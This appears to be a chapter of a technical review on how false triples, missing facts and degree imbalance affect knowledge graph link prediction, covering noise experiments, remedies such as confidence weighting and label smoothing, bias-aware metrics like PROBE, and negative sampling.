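Most graphs lack many true facts and contain some false ones. To measure the effect on a model, researchers damage a fairly clean graph on purpose, retrain the model and see how far the test score falls. They can delete triples, replace true triples with false ones, or add false triples while keeping all the true ones. In a graph of 100 true triples, deleting 20 leaves 80. Replacing 20 leaves the same 80 plus 20 false ones, for a noise rate of 20%. Adding 20 false triples leaves all 100 true ones, for a noise rate of 20/120, or 17%. Papers describe both replacement and addition as "20% noise", although only replacement removes true triples.

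### Facts that a program extracted from the web

Artificial errors may differ from real ones. In *Sparsity and Noise* (2017), Pujara, Augustine and Getoor trained four embedding models on a graph with real errors, NELL165, which was produced by NELL, a program that extracts facts from web pages. The graph holds about a million candidate facts about 820,000 entities, and only about 35% of the candidates are correct. The average entity appears in about 3 triples, compared with 79 in FB15k.

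The models had to separate true from false among 4,500 hand-labelled facts. The table gives two measures based on precision, the share of accepted facts that are true, and recall, the share of true facts that are accepted. The area under the precision–recall curve is the average precision as facts are accepted in order of their score. F1 combines precision and recall at a single cut-off.

| Method | Area under curve | F1 |
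|---|---|---|
| PSL-KGI | 0.891 | 0.848 |
| Cut-off on NELL's confidence | 0.873 | 0.828 |
| STransE | 0.784 | 0.783 |
| NELL's own selection | 0.765 | 0.673 |
| TransE | 0.726 | 0.783 |
| HolE | 0.710 | 0.783 |
| TransH | 0.701 | 0.783 |

Trusting the facts NELL was most confident about worked better than any embedding model. PSL-KGI, a probabilistic model that judges all the facts together and applies rules about which ones are compatible, did best. Oddly, the four embedding models had identical F1 scores. Accepting every fact would give an F1 of 0.783 if 64% of the test facts were true, so the models may not have found a useful cut-off. With that share of true facts, a random order would have an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.64, and TransH's 0.701 is not much better.

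The comparison is a little unfair to the embedding models, because they did not use NELL's confidence in each fact. The confidence cut-off also can't replace these models, because it can't score facts that NELL never extracted. But these are the only real extraction errors in any of the experiments below, and the embedding models handled them badly.

### Deleting, replacing and adding triples

NELL's facts are both sparse and unreliable. To separate the two problems, Pujara and colleagues damaged FB15k in controlled ways and measured Hits@10. They first deleted triples, either at random or by removing whole relations. With half the triples gone, Hits@10 was up to 60% higher when they removed whole relations than when they deleted at random. The remaining relations kept all their examples, so a model could still learn accurate vectors for them, whereas random deletion halved the examples of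 every relation. Random deletion reduced the performance of TransH and HolE more than that of TransE and STransE.

Real gaps may well do more harm than random deletion. FB15k is so dense that its average entity still has about 40 triples after half are deleted, compared with 16 in Freebase as a whole. Random deletion also thins the graph fairly evenly, while real gaps leave some entities with almost no links.

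The next experiment compared random deletion with corruption, which replaces the head, relation or tail of a triple with a wrong one. For all four models, corrupting triples lowered Hits@10 more than deleting the same number, and this difference stayed roughly constant as the number of affected triples increased.

The small graph about bupropion shows why. If the training triple (varenicline, treats, nicotine dependence) is missing, training no longer pulls the point varenicline + *treats*, at (3, 2), towards nicotine dependence. If the false triple (varenicline, treats, CHRNA3) replaces it, training instead pulls the point towards CHRNA3 at (4, 4). The false triple also moves the vector for *treats*, which all the drugs share, so an error about varenicline slightly shifts the predictions for bupropion.

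In their last experiment, which tested only TransE, Pujara and colleagues deleted 300,000 triples from FB15k and then added increasing numbers of triples, some of them false. Hits@10 rose steadily when few of the added triples were false. When more were false, it rose at first, then levelled off or fell. Even when 90% were false, the model ended up slightly better than with no additions.

This doesn't contradict the result on corruption, because here the false triples displaced no true ones. FB15k has 483,142 training triples, so about 183,000 remained after the deletion. Adding 100,000 triples at 90% noise would add 90,000 false facts and 10,000 true ones, increasing the number of true facts by 5%. The false ones probably do little harm for their number because they pull in different directions. Suppose a drug's answer is a point on a line, set by the average of ten triples. If eight true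 triples pull it to 0 and two random false ones pull it to −5 and +5, the average is still 0. Random errors seldom cancel exactly, but 10,000 true facts that fit the same patterns can outweigh a much larger number of false ones that fit none. A corrupted triple also keeps two of its three parts, so it may still teach the model which sorts of entity a relation connects.

FB15k's leakage may also explain part of the gain, since some of the restored true triples were presumably reversed copies of test triples. The result therefore weakly supports Pujara and colleagues' suggestion that a large, unreliable collection of facts may be better than a very sparse, accurate one.

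Later work also finds that losing true facts usually harms link prediction more than gaining false ones. In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026) deleted or added 2% to 10% of the triples in seven graphs and retrained six embedding models. They selected the triples at random or in one of five ways based on a model's scores, and reported the largest loss of MRR for each model. The table gives the range of these losses across the six models at the 10% level, for five of the graphs. NELL-995-h100 is a cleaner extract from NELL, UMLS is a small medical graph, and CoDEx-S is a smaller version of CoDEx-M.

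| Graph | Largest loss of MRR from deleting 10% | Largest loss of MRR from adding 10% |
|---|---|---|
| UMLS | 18.6–24.7% | 2.5–7.3% |
| CoDEx-S | 15.3–19.1% | 0.1–7.2% |
| FB15k-237 | 7.1–60.9% | 1.7–9.4% |
| WN18RR | 14.7–37.3% | 1.5–14.2% |
| NELL-995-h100 | 6.5–13.7% | 3.1–12.1% |

Across the seven graphs, deleting triples did more harm than adding them in 41 of the 42 combinations of graph and model. Each figure in the table is the worst of six results, so it overstates the typical loss. Chance in training also affects the results. One model, Keci, lost 23.7% on FB15k-237 with 6% of the triples deleted, 12.3% with 8% deleted, and 60.9% with 10% deleted.

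Some additions raised MRR, by up to 18.2% on a graph of 14 nations and by 0.2% to 4.7% on UMLS at the 10% level. The gains came mostly from adding triples that a model already ranked near the top. The graph did not list these triples, but nobody had checked that they were false, and some were probably true. So a test that adds unlisted triples to damage the graph may also partly repair it.

### Do language models cope better with errors?

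A system with a second source of information should depend less on the graph. *DrKGC* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller models to shortlist 20 candidates, then has the language model Llama 3 choose among them, with vectors computed from the surrounding triples as extra input. Replacing 20% of WN18RR's training triples with random false ones lowered its MRR by 7.9% and its Hits@1 by 7.6%.

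That loss is small for so much damage. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues replaced only 6% of the same graph's triples at random, and eight embedding models lost 6.9% to 30.9% of their MRR.

However, Xiao and colleagues also tried leaving the graph's vectors out of the language model's input. MRR fell from 0.716 to 0.669 (6.6%), so corrupting a fifth of the graph did about as much harm as removing those vectors. Most of the system's score on WN18RR seems to come from the shortlist and from what Llama 3 learned in pretraining. As the previous section described, an older language model appears to have memorised most of the descriptions of WN18RR's entities, and Llama 3 may have done the same. If so, the system could be much less robust on facts that nobody has written about. *HERGC*, a related system by Xiao and Zhang (2025), also uses images of the entities.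 False triples don't alter the images or descriptions, but these can't help predict a fact that neither reflects.

### Why 0.1% label noise is not 0.1% false triples

Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, damaged the training of five embedding models on five graphs at three points: the triples, the labels and the vectors. The scores collapsed at only 0.1% noise. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the difference comes from what the researchers counted.

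During training, the models took a head and a relation, such as (varenicline, treats, ?), and scored every entity as a possible tail, rather than sampling negatives. The target was a label vector with a 1 for each tail the graph lists for that head and relation, and a 0 for every other entity. In the small graph, this vector has a 1 for nicotine dependence and a 0 for the other five entities.

Label noise inverted whole vectors. In the example, nicotine dependence would change to 0 and the other five entities to 1, so the model would learn that varenicline treats terminal insomnia, CHRNA3 and varenicline itself. This deletes one true triple and adds five false ones. In WN18RR, which has 40,943 entities, inverting one vector adds more than 40,000 false triples.

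The total follows from multiplication. WN18RR has 86,835 training triples, and 0.1% of them is about 87. If each has its own label vector, inverting 87 vectors adds

87 × 40,943 ≈ 3.6 million false triples,

or about 41 for every true one. Measured as the share of training triples that are false, the noise rate is about 98%. (Triples with the same head and relation share a vector, so the real number is somewhat lower.) MRR fell close to zero on WN18RR, FB15k-237 and NELL-995-h100. The settings that Kapoor and colleagues list start at 1%, so the figure of 0.1% may be a slip, and in that case the flood of false triples was ten times larger still.

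The effect was milder on the two small graphs. UMLS has only 135 entities, so inverting one of its vectors adds at most 134 false triples. Because the damage from each inverted vector grows with the number of entities, percentages of label noise are not comparable across graphs.

Damage to the triples themselves had the smallest effect of the three. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the head or the relation in a share of the training examples. On four of the five graphs, nearly all the models performed clearly worse once that share reached 32%, and on FB15k-237 some got worse once it reached 8%. On NELL-995-h100, performance declined little or not at all, and small amounts of noise raised some scores. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the models from fitting their training data too closely.

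These losses look small next to those in *When Confidence Turns Against You*, where randomly replacing 6% caused losses of up to 11.5% on NELL-995-h100. One possible reason is that Kapoor and colleagues applied the damage batch by batch during training. If they chose new examples to corrupt in each pass through the data, the model would still train on the correct version of every fact in most passes, whereas a false triple stored in a graph is present in every pass.

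For the third kind of damage, Kapoor and colleagues added random numbers to some of the vectors before each pass. MRR fell on all five graphs when they disturbed at least 16% of the vectors, and on the two small graphs when they disturbed as little as 1% or 2%. This test measures the stability of training and involves no false facts.

### Random errors and plausible ones

Most of these experiments choose the wrong entity at random from the whole graph, which gives triples like (varenicline, treats, CHRNA3), where a drug treats a gene. People and programs are more likely to confuse similar things. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) therefore used wrong entities that appeared elsewhere in the graph in the same position with the same relation, so a false nationality is always a country. They added these false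 triples to FB15k-237 in numbers equal to 10%, 20% and 40% of the true ones, giving noise rates of 9%, 17% and 29%.

MRR fell by 13% for TransE and DistMult, 12% for ConvE and 9% for RotatE between the lowest and highest noise levels. On the original FB15k, over a similar range, it fell by 42% for DistMult and only 6% for RotatE. Zhang and colleagues do not compare these results with results under equal amounts of purely random noise, so we can't determine from them how much more harm plausible errors do than random ones.

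The small graph at least shows why plausible errors are harder to detect. Varenicline + *treats* is at (3, 2). The false triple (varenicline, treats, CHRNA3) has a distance of 3, so it stands out as a poor fit. If the graph also contained (varenicline, treats, depression), which is not an accepted use of the drug, that triple's distance would be only 1. It would also have circumstantial support, because varenicline and bupropion bind the same gene and bupropion treats depression.

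Real errors may also repeat. A program that confuses two drugs with similar names will attach many of one drug's facts to the other. In the example with ten triples on a line, two random errors at −5 and +5 left the average at 0. If both errors point to the same wrong answer at +5, the average moves to 1. The gap widens with more errors, because the combined pull of random errors grows only with the square root of their number, while that of identical errors grows in proportion to their number. Repeated errors are also consistent with one another, so they look more like a genuine pattern as they accumulate.

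The false triples that Zhang and colleagues used are plausible but unrelated to one another, so they do not test the effect of repeated errors. NELL165 probably contains repeated errors, because a single program extracted all of it, but nobody separated their effect from the effect of sparsity.

### Giving doubtful triples less weight

An obvious remedy is to let a model learn less from triples that look wrong. In 2018, Ruobing Xie and colleagues introduced CKRL, which gives every training triple a confidence. In its simplest form, such a method multiplies each term of the TransE loss by the triple's confidence C:

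C × max(0, γ + d(training triple) − d(made-up triple)).

In the earlier example, with γ = 2, the true triple (varenicline, treats, nicotine dependence) had an unweighted loss of 1 when bupropion replaced varenicline. For the false triple (varenicline, treats, CHRNA3), the distance is 3 and the same replacement increases it to 4, so the loss is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. Without weights, the two triples have equal influence. With a confidence of 0.9 for the true triple and 0.1 for the false one, the losses become 0.9 and 0.1, so the true triple has nine times as much influence.

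The right confidences are hard to find. According to Zhang and colleagues, CKRL infers a triple's confidence from how well the triple fits the current vectors and from other paths between its two entities. The false triple (varenicline, treats, depression) scores well on both, so it would keep most of its weight. A true fact about a poorly connected entity has few paths to support it and could wrongly lose weight.

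Other methods make a yes-or-no decision about each triple. The simplest trains a model, drops the lowest-scoring triples and trains again. NoiGAN instead trains a second network to recognise noise. Zhang and colleagues train a small program for each relation, called an agent, to decide which triples to keep. An agent earns a reward of

average score of the kept triples + α × share of triples kept,

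where α is a small constant. Without the second term, the agents kept only a few high-scoring triples and threw away most of the true ones. Agents for similar relations also share part of what they learn. The table gives TransE's MRR on FB15k-237 with each remedy and different amounts of added false triples.

| Training method | 10% added | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.192 |
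| Drop low-scoring triples | 0.224 | 0.209 | 0.195 |
| CKRL | 0.227 | 0.209 | 0.195 |
| NoiGAN | 0.228 | 0.212 | 0.199 |
| Agents | 0.231 | 0.230 | 0.226 |

Confidence weights barely helped at the highest noise level. The agents did much better, scoring higher with 40% false triples added than the unprotected model did with 10%. Still, a better model mattered more than any remedy, since RotatE scored 0.273 without protection at the highest noise level.

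The experiment makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Zhang and colleagues tuned every method on clean validation data, which the owner of an unreliable graph would have only after checking some triples by hand. The errors were also independent, so other triples rarely supported a false one. All of these methods evaluate a triple by its fit with the rest of the graph, which can be very good for a systematic error.

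### Making the model less certain

Soft labels don't require anyone to identify the false triples. Ordinary training labels a triple 1 if it is in the graph and 0 if it is absent, which encourages the model to become completely certain of both. Memariani, Röder and colleagues (2025), in *Link Prediction Under Non-targeted Attacks*, illustrate the problem with a model that gives Jupiter a probability of 0.94 as the planet that Titan orbits, and Saturn, the correct answer, only 0.83. Label smoothing uses soft labels instead, such as 0.95 and 0.05.

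With the usual loss, binary cross-entropy, the push on a triple's score equals its label minus the model's current probability. If the graph contains a false triple and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, a hard label of 1 pushes the score up with a strength of 0.5, and a soft label of 0.95 pushes it up with 0.45. At a probability of 0.97, the hard label still pushes the score up by 0.03, but the soft label pushes it down by 0.02. Smoothing therefore weakens the early effect of a false triple by only a tenth, but it stops the label from pushing the triple's probability above 0.95. It affects true triples in the graph in the same way. Unlisted triples get a label of 0.05 instead of 0, which puts less pressure on the model to reject true facts that the graph lacks.

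Memariani, Röder and colleagues tested several kinds of soft label on six embedding models and five graphs, with random noise ratios from 0 to 0.64. At least one kind produced a statistically significant improvement in MRR in 41 of 48 groups of experiments. The improvements may have been small, though, because even a small gain can be significant in a study with 8,760 runs.

The right amount of smoothing depends on the model and the graph, and searching for it took 50 training runs for each combination of the two. An adaptive version that increases smoothing when the model seems to be growing overconfident did better with less compute. The researchers leave systematic extraction errors, and mistakes in how a graph's categories fit together, to future work.

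### Protecting the vectors

Denoising targets a different kind of damage, random shifts in an entity's vector. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*, add random noise to the vectors during training and have the model estimate what they added. The loss becomes

ordinary loss + λ × ‖added noise − estimated noise‖²,

where λ sets the importance of the second task. The model should learn to treat a slightly displaced vector as if it were in its original place.

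They also calculate how far a vector can move before the model's answer might change. To do this, they add noise with standard deviation σ to a question 1,000 times and count how often the model still returns the correct entity. From this count they derive a share p that the true rate exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If p is above one half, the certified radius is

σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For p = 0.84 the radius is about σ, and for p = 0.6 it is about 0.25σ. Any shift shorter than the radius, in any direction, leaves the correct entity as the model's most frequent answer under noise.

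On FB15k-237, denoising raised the MRR of TuckER from 0.255 to 0.294 under the weaker of two noise levels and from 0.141 to 0.286 under the stronger one. On undisturbed vectors, the improvement was about 0.4%. Denoising hardly changed the certified guarantee. The average radius rose from 0.520σ to 0.526σ, and the share of test questions with any certified radius stayed at 25.3%.

In a second version of the work, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) also report gains on questions that require several steps of reasoning. They name false triples as one source of shifts in the vectors. But a false triple acts during training, when it moves the vectors of two entities and a relation together and in a particular direction. Robustness to noise in the vectors is therefore not yet evidence of robustness to errors in the graph. Converting a certified radius into a number of tolerable false triples would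 require knowing how far each one moves the vectors.

### Facts that someone planted

Anyone can edit some public graphs, and some people vandalize them. An attacker may want to make a model worse in general or change its answer to one question. *When Confidence Turns Against You* measures the first kind of harm by replacing 6% of the training triples, chosen either at random or with the help of a model's scores. The table shows the loss of MRR, averaged over the eight models.

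| Graph | Random replacement | Selected replacement |
|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| UMLS | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| FB15k-237 | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| NELL-995-h100 | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| WN18RR | 13.7% | 19.4% |

Selected replacement did more damage than random replacement on every graph, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers tried ten groups of triples and reported the most harmful one for each model, so selected replacement had ten chances to produce a high figure and random replacement had one. One model, RotatE, lost less on UMLS from selected replacement (6.3%) than from random replacement (10.1%).

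UMLS, the only medical graph of the five, is a poor stand-in for a graph used in medicine. It has just 135 entities, which are broad medical categories rather than individual drugs or patients. Six per cent of its training triples amounts to only 313, while the same share of PrimeKG's four million would be about 243,000. An attacker would struggle to add that many false facts unnoticed.

A few planted facts that change one answer are a more realistic threat to a medical graph. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) reviews research on such targeted attacks, which change a small number of training triples to raise or lower a model's score for a chosen fact. A successful attack could make a model recommend the wrong drug for one disease with almost no change in its overall MRR. For example, FB15k-237 has 20,466 test triples, which give 40,932 test questions. If an attack moves the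 correct answer to one of these questions from rank 1 to rank 1,000, MRR falls by about 0.00002.

The available defences are incomplete. The operator of a prediction service could withhold its exact scores, but *Mind The Margins* found broadly similar patterns of damage when the triples were chosen using other models instead of the one under attack. Withholding scores would therefore give limited protection if the graph is public. Zhang and colleagues' agents removed independent errors well, but an attacker can plant several facts that support one another. Wikidata relies on people to approve or reject statements, which takes a lot of work on a large graph. Reviewing only the facts behind a prediction that someone intends to act on is more practical. A method that lists the paths behind each prediction, such as Himmelstein and colleagues', shows a reviewer where to start.

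## Why are predictions worse for entities with few links?

Even in a graph without leaks or errors, some entities have far more links than others. In FB15k-237, the average entity takes part in 37 training triples and the most common one in 7,614. In YAGO3-10, according to Moon, the average is 17.5 and the maximum is 61,044. An entity's degree is the number of triples it takes part in. Models usually do much worse when the answer is an entity of low degree.

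### How common entities gain an advantage

A model learns an entity's vector from the triples that contain it. Suppose a graph has 1,000 *treats* triples covering 100 diseases, with depression as the tail of 200 and nicotine dependence as the tail of only 2. Each pass through the data pulls depression's vector towards its drugs 200 times and nicotine dependence's vector twice. If training also creates one negative per triple by replacing the tail with a random disease, each disease appears in about 10 negatives per pass. Nicotine dependence therefore gets about five times as many updates from negatives as from facts.

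The same counts make depression a safe guess for a drug about which the model knows nothing. Under binary cross-entropy, as before, the push on a score is the label minus the model's current probability p. For depression, the pushes from 200 true examples and 10 negatives balance when

200(1 − p) = 10p, so p = 200/210 = 0.95.

For nicotine dependence, 2(1 − p) = 10p gives p = 0.17. The model will put depression near the top for any unfamiliar drug.

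The usual test rewards models that do well on common entities. With a random split, the test questions come from the same uneven graph as the training data, so common entities supply most of the answers. Suppose that eight of ten test questions have the answer depression, one has nicotine dependence and one has narcolepsy. A model that is good only at predicting depression can outscore one that is fairly good at predicting all three.

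| Model | Rank of depression (8 questions) | Rank of nicotine dependence (1) | Rank of narcolepsy (1) | MRR | Average with each disease counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Model A scores much higher on MRR but lower when every disease is weighted equally. Rossi and colleagues warn that this can happen on the standard test sets, where a model can score well by predicting links well for a few over-represented entities, even while doing poorly on most of the graph.

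### Which links help

An entity's links don't all help equally. In a comparison of 16 embedding models, Rossi and colleagues counted two kinds of "peers" for each test question. If the question is (bupropion, treats, ?) and the answer is nicotine dependence, varenicline is a source peer because the training data also lists it as a treatment for nicotine dependence. Depression is a target peer because the training data lists it as another condition bupropion treats. Accuracy rose with the number of source peers, which are examples of the right answer, and fell with the number of target peers, which compete with it. Part of that fall may come from the test itself, since a question with many recorded answers probably also has many unrecorded ones, which the test counts as wrong.

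Shomer, Jin and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a different analysis in *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*. On FB15k-237, the degree of the hidden entity affected accuracy much more than the degree of the known one. They then split the hidden entity's incoming links into those with the relation in the question and all others. When they held the number of links with that relation roughly constant, the number of other links made little difference. Accuracy therefore depends most on how many training triples have the same relation and answer as the test question, which is the number of source peers. The table gives TuckER's MRR for different values of this count.

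| Training triples with the same relation and answer | FB15k-237 | CoDEx-M | NELL-995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.104 | 0.100 | 0.370 |
| 1–9 | 0.147 | 0.083 | 0.582 |
| 10–49 | 0.385 | 0.352 | 0.692 |
| 50 or more | 0.714 | 0.639 | 0.906 |

If the pattern holds in medicine, a disease with hundreds of gene links but only one recorded treatment will still be hard to predict as the answer to a question about treatments. But the table doesn't prove that the model has learned better vectors for common answers. The same pattern would appear if the model just guessed a common answer each time, such as *male* for every question about gender.

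Repeating the rare triples during training doesn't solve the problem. When Shomer and colleagues tried this with two models on three graphs, the overall MRR fell in all six cases, and the MRR for answers with 1 to 9 examples rose in only two. One difficulty is that a triple contains two entities, so repeating it for a rare entity may also repeat a common one.

Their own method, KG-Mixup, creates artificial triples instead. When an answer has few examples for a relation, the method takes one of them and another triple with the same tail, and blends the heads and relations:

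new head = λ × head₁ + (1 − λ) × head₂

new relation = λ × relation₁ + (1 − λ) × relation₂

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. In the small graph, it could blend (varenicline, treats, nicotine dependence) with (CHRNA3, associated with, nicotine dependence), so that what the model knows about the gene also helps it to predict the disease as an answer about treatments. On FB15k-237, this raised the MRR for answers with 1 to 9 examples from 0.124 to 0.139 for ConvE and from 0.147 to 0.156 for TuckER. The gains are statistically significant, but both models remain far below their scores of 0.35 or more on answers with 10 to 49 examples.

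### PROBE: giving rare answers more weight

A tester can at least stop common entities from dominating the score. PROBE, the measure that *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* introduced in 2025, has one setting for how harshly it punishes a poor rank and another for how much extra weight it gives to rare answers. An answer at rank r among n candidates earns

s = 1 − (1 − r^(−α)) / (1 − n^(−α)).

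First place always scores 1 and last place scores 0. At α = 1, the score is almost the same as the reciprocal rank. Lowering α raises the scores of the ranks in between. With FB15k-237's 14,541 entities, rank 10 scores 0.10 at α = 1 and 0.52 at α = 0.25.

Each question then gets the weight

w = 1 / (ε + δ)^β,

where δ is the number of training triples that contain the hidden entity and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The final score is the weighted average Σws / Σw. At β = 0 all questions count equally, as in MRR.

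Suppose that in the earlier example depression has a degree of 80 and the other two diseases have a degree of 10 each. With α = 1 and many candidates, model A scores 0.82 at β = 0, 0.67 at β = 0.4 and 0.49 at β = 0.8, just below the 0.50 that model B scores at every β. At β = 1, where each disease has the same total weight, model A scores 0.40.

In 2026 Moon changed the weight by adding a second factor, based on the share of the entity's triples that have the relation in question. Barack Obama, for example, is a common entity but hardly ever appears with a relation about membership of a sports team. If d(e) is the entity's degree, d(e, r) the number of its triples with relation r, and T the number of triples in the graph, the two popularity terms multiply to

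d(e)/2T × d(e, r)/d(e) = d(e, r)/2T.

The degree cancels out, so apart from the small constants, the new weight depends only on how often the entity occurs with this relation. This count is close to the one that Shomer and colleagues found most important.

The change matters for comparisons between models. The table gives scores on WN18RR with α = 1. RNNLogic and pLogicNet learn logical rules.

| Model | 2025 version, β = 0 | 2025 version, β = 0.8 | 2026 version, β = 0 | 2026 version, β = 0.8 |
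|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNNLogic | 0.482 | 0.368 | 0.481 | 0.082 |
| pLogicNet | 0.474 | 0.354 | 0.496 | 0.135 |
| TuckER | 0.469 | 0.367 | 0.463 | 0.079 |
| RotatE | 0.464 | 0.375 | 0.464 | 0.120 |

In the 2025 version, extra weight on rare answers moves RotatE from last place to first and pLogicNet from second place to last. In the 2026 version, pLogicNet comes first at both settings. The new weights are one possible reason, but pLogicNet's unweighted score also rose between the two studies, so the model itself probably differed slightly. The result on FB15k-237 is more consistent. TuckER leads without weights in both versions, and pLogicNet overtakes it at β = 0.8.

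Penalising poor ranks less can also change the order of the models. In the 2025 study, lowering α from 1 to 0.25 on WN18RR moved RNNLogic from first to third and RotatE from last to second. RNNLogic ranks more correct answers first, while RotatE ranks more of them between second and hundredth.

There is no correct value of β. *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* recommends more than 0.4 for users who need facts about rare entities, but high values make the score depend on few questions. At β = 1 in the example above, two of the ten questions carry two thirds of the weight, so one lucky rank on either of them could decide which model scores best. A tester should therefore choose β before seeing the results.

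### Random links that raise a gene's rank

A candidate can also rank highly because it has many links, even when there is no evidence for it. Bonner, Kirik and colleagues (2021), in *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, trained TransE on Hetionet and used it to rank genes by their association with each of the graph's 137 diseases. For every disease, genes with more links tended to score higher. When a disease had few links, many well-connected genes outranked the genes linked to it in the training data. On held-out triples, MRR was 0.053 for genes with more than 1,000 links and 0.006 for genes with fewer than 200. Four other embedding models also gave well-connected genes higher scores, though the effect was weakest in ComplEx.

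This correlation might just mean that well-connected genes really are involved in more diseases. To test whether links themselves raise a gene's score, Bonner and colleagues changed the links of individual genes and retrained the model. The gene TRG had only one link and ranked last for both breast cancer and a rare eye disease. When they gave it random links of permitted types, with no biological meaning, it rose to near the top for both.

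They also studied UBC, a gene for ubiquitin, a protein that cells use to mark other proteins for destruction. UBC has almost 10,000 links in Hetionet, nearly ten times as many as any other gene, but only one of them is to a disease. TransE nevertheless put it in the top 100 for every disease. Replacing the entities at the other end of its links with random ones of the same type improved its rank for the four diseases tested. In OpenBioLink, another biomedical graph, many genes have about as many links as UBC. Its rank there for five diseases was between 232 and 3,329.

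So adding links can raise a gene's rank regardless of what the links mean. But these experiments changed one gene at a time, and they can't show how much of a model's accuracy on known facts comes from degree.

### Shuffling all the treatments

Brière and colleagues tested this as part of their study of leakage. They shuffled the diseases among all the treatment triples in a graph, so that each drug kept its number of diseases and each disease its number of drugs. In the small graph, shuffling could turn (varenicline, treats, nicotine dependence) and (bupropion, treats, depression) into (varenicline, treats, depression) and (bupropion, treats, nicotine dependence). (The last of these happens to be true, but that would be rare in a large graph.)

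The graph was shuffled before the data was split, so the test answers were random too. Pharmacology can't help a model predict a random pair, but the model can still learn which drugs and diseases occur often. Its score on the shuffled graph should therefore measure how well it can predict from popularity alone.

| Graph | Model | MRR for treatments, original | MRR for treatments, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
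| ShepherdKG | RESCAL | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| ShepherdKG | ANALOGY | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| ShepherdKG | ComplEx | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| BioKG | GCNmax | 0.54 | 0.50 |

This shows that the three embedding models do not predict treatments on ShepherdKG from degree alone. They rely on information about which drug goes with which disease, but they may use degree as well. For example, a model might learn that bupropion treats psychiatric conditions and then pick the condition with the most links. Shuffling would ruin its accuracy by removing the first step, even though the second step relies entirely on degree. In fact, every model did better on test triples in which the drug or the disease had more than 10 treatment triples in training than on the rest.

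GCNmax's result is harder to explain, because it kept 93% of its score when the answers were random. Brière and colleagues found that the GNN models' vectors do encode degree, but they suggest that the shuffle may also have preserved other features of the graph that these models can use. If the shuffle was thorough, though, only frequency should predict a random pair, so it is hard to see how such features would help. Frequency could give an MRR of 0.50 only if a few entities made up a large share of the answers. The scoring may also be at fault, for example if it treats ties too generously. Ranking the candidates by frequency alone on the same shuffled triples would help settle the matter.

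Whatever the cause, a model with no information about which drugs treat which diseases could get most of GCNmax's score of 0.54. GCNmax scored only 0.002 on an outside list of treatments for rare diseases, so the 0.54 is poor evidence that it had learned any pharmacology.

The other combinations of graph and model add little evidence. The GNN models on ShepherdKG and the embedding models on BioKG predicted treatments poorly even before the shuffle, with MRRs of 0.07 or less. On Hetionet, the embedding models lost only part of their accuracy, but the test had just 76 treatment triples.

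Bonner and colleagues and Brière and colleagues measured different things, which may be why their results for the embedding models seem to conflict. Bonner and colleagues examined the scores of all genes, most of which have no recorded link to the disease, while Brière and colleagues examined the ranks of recorded treatments. A model can rank thousands of candidates largely by degree and still place a few correct answers above the rest because it has learned specific pairings. The studies also used different relations and mostly different graphs. If both are right, a good test score on known treatments does little to rule out baseless suggestions of highly linked entities among the unlisted candidates, which are the ones a researcher wants to use.

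### Negatives that are equally common

Random negatives help give common entities their advantage, so an obvious remedy is to choose negatives whose entities are as common as the true answers. Cappelletti, Rekerle and colleagues (2024) do this in *Node-degree aware edge sampling mitigates inflated classification performance*. They draw two true links at random and join the start of one to the end of the other, drawing again if the result is a known link. An entity with 100 times as many links as another then appears in about 100 times as many negatives.

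In the example with 1,000 treatments, depression would now be a false tail about 200 times per pass and nicotine dependence about twice. The pushes balance when 200(1 − p) = 200p for depression and 2(1 − p) = 2p for nicotine dependence, so p is 0.5 for both and depression is no longer the safer guess.

Cappelletti and colleagues mainly studied how negatives affect testing. One of their graphs contains 2,445 pairs of genes for which a cell can survive losing either gene but not both. Of these pairs, 85% include at least one of the same 20 genes. Most randomly chosen pairs include none of the 20, so a classifier can reject them without using any biological information. The researchers trained a simple classifier on vectors computed from random walks through the graph. They measured its performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.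 For one method, the coefficient was 0.49 with random negatives and 0.26 with negatives whose genes were as common as those in the real pairs. For links between drugs and proteins in a second graph, it fell from 0.90 to 0.17.

The effect isn't always so large. In the CoDEx experiment described earlier, drawing false tails in proportion to their frequency lowered most models' accuracy by only about five percentage points. Many of those tails were probably still easy to reject because they were of the wrong type, such as a country in place of an occupation. Cappelletti and colleagues also found one method, HOPE, whose score on the gene pairs hardly changed, and they did not test the embedding models that most of the studies above used. But the ordinary ranking test may have a similar weakness, because it compares the right answer with every entity in the graph, and most of those are rare.

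The fairer choice of negatives depends on how someone will use the model. Cappelletti and colleagues argue that biologists often want new links for entities that already have many, so the model has to choose among common candidates. For a search through all possible pairs, most of which involve rare entities, random negatives may be closer to the real task.

### When degree is informative

Removing the influence of degree can also discard real information. If a fifth of all drugs really did treat depression, depression would be a sensible first guess for an unknown drug. Bonner and colleagues accept that some genes have many functions and contribute to many diseases. They also expect a gene with several known disease links to be more likely to have another than an uncharacterised gene.

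An entity's degree also reflects how much attention it has received. A gene may have few links because it does little or because few people have studied it, and the graph looks the same in both cases. New discoveries don't fully separate the two explanations, because researchers will probably keep finding more links for the genes they already study most.

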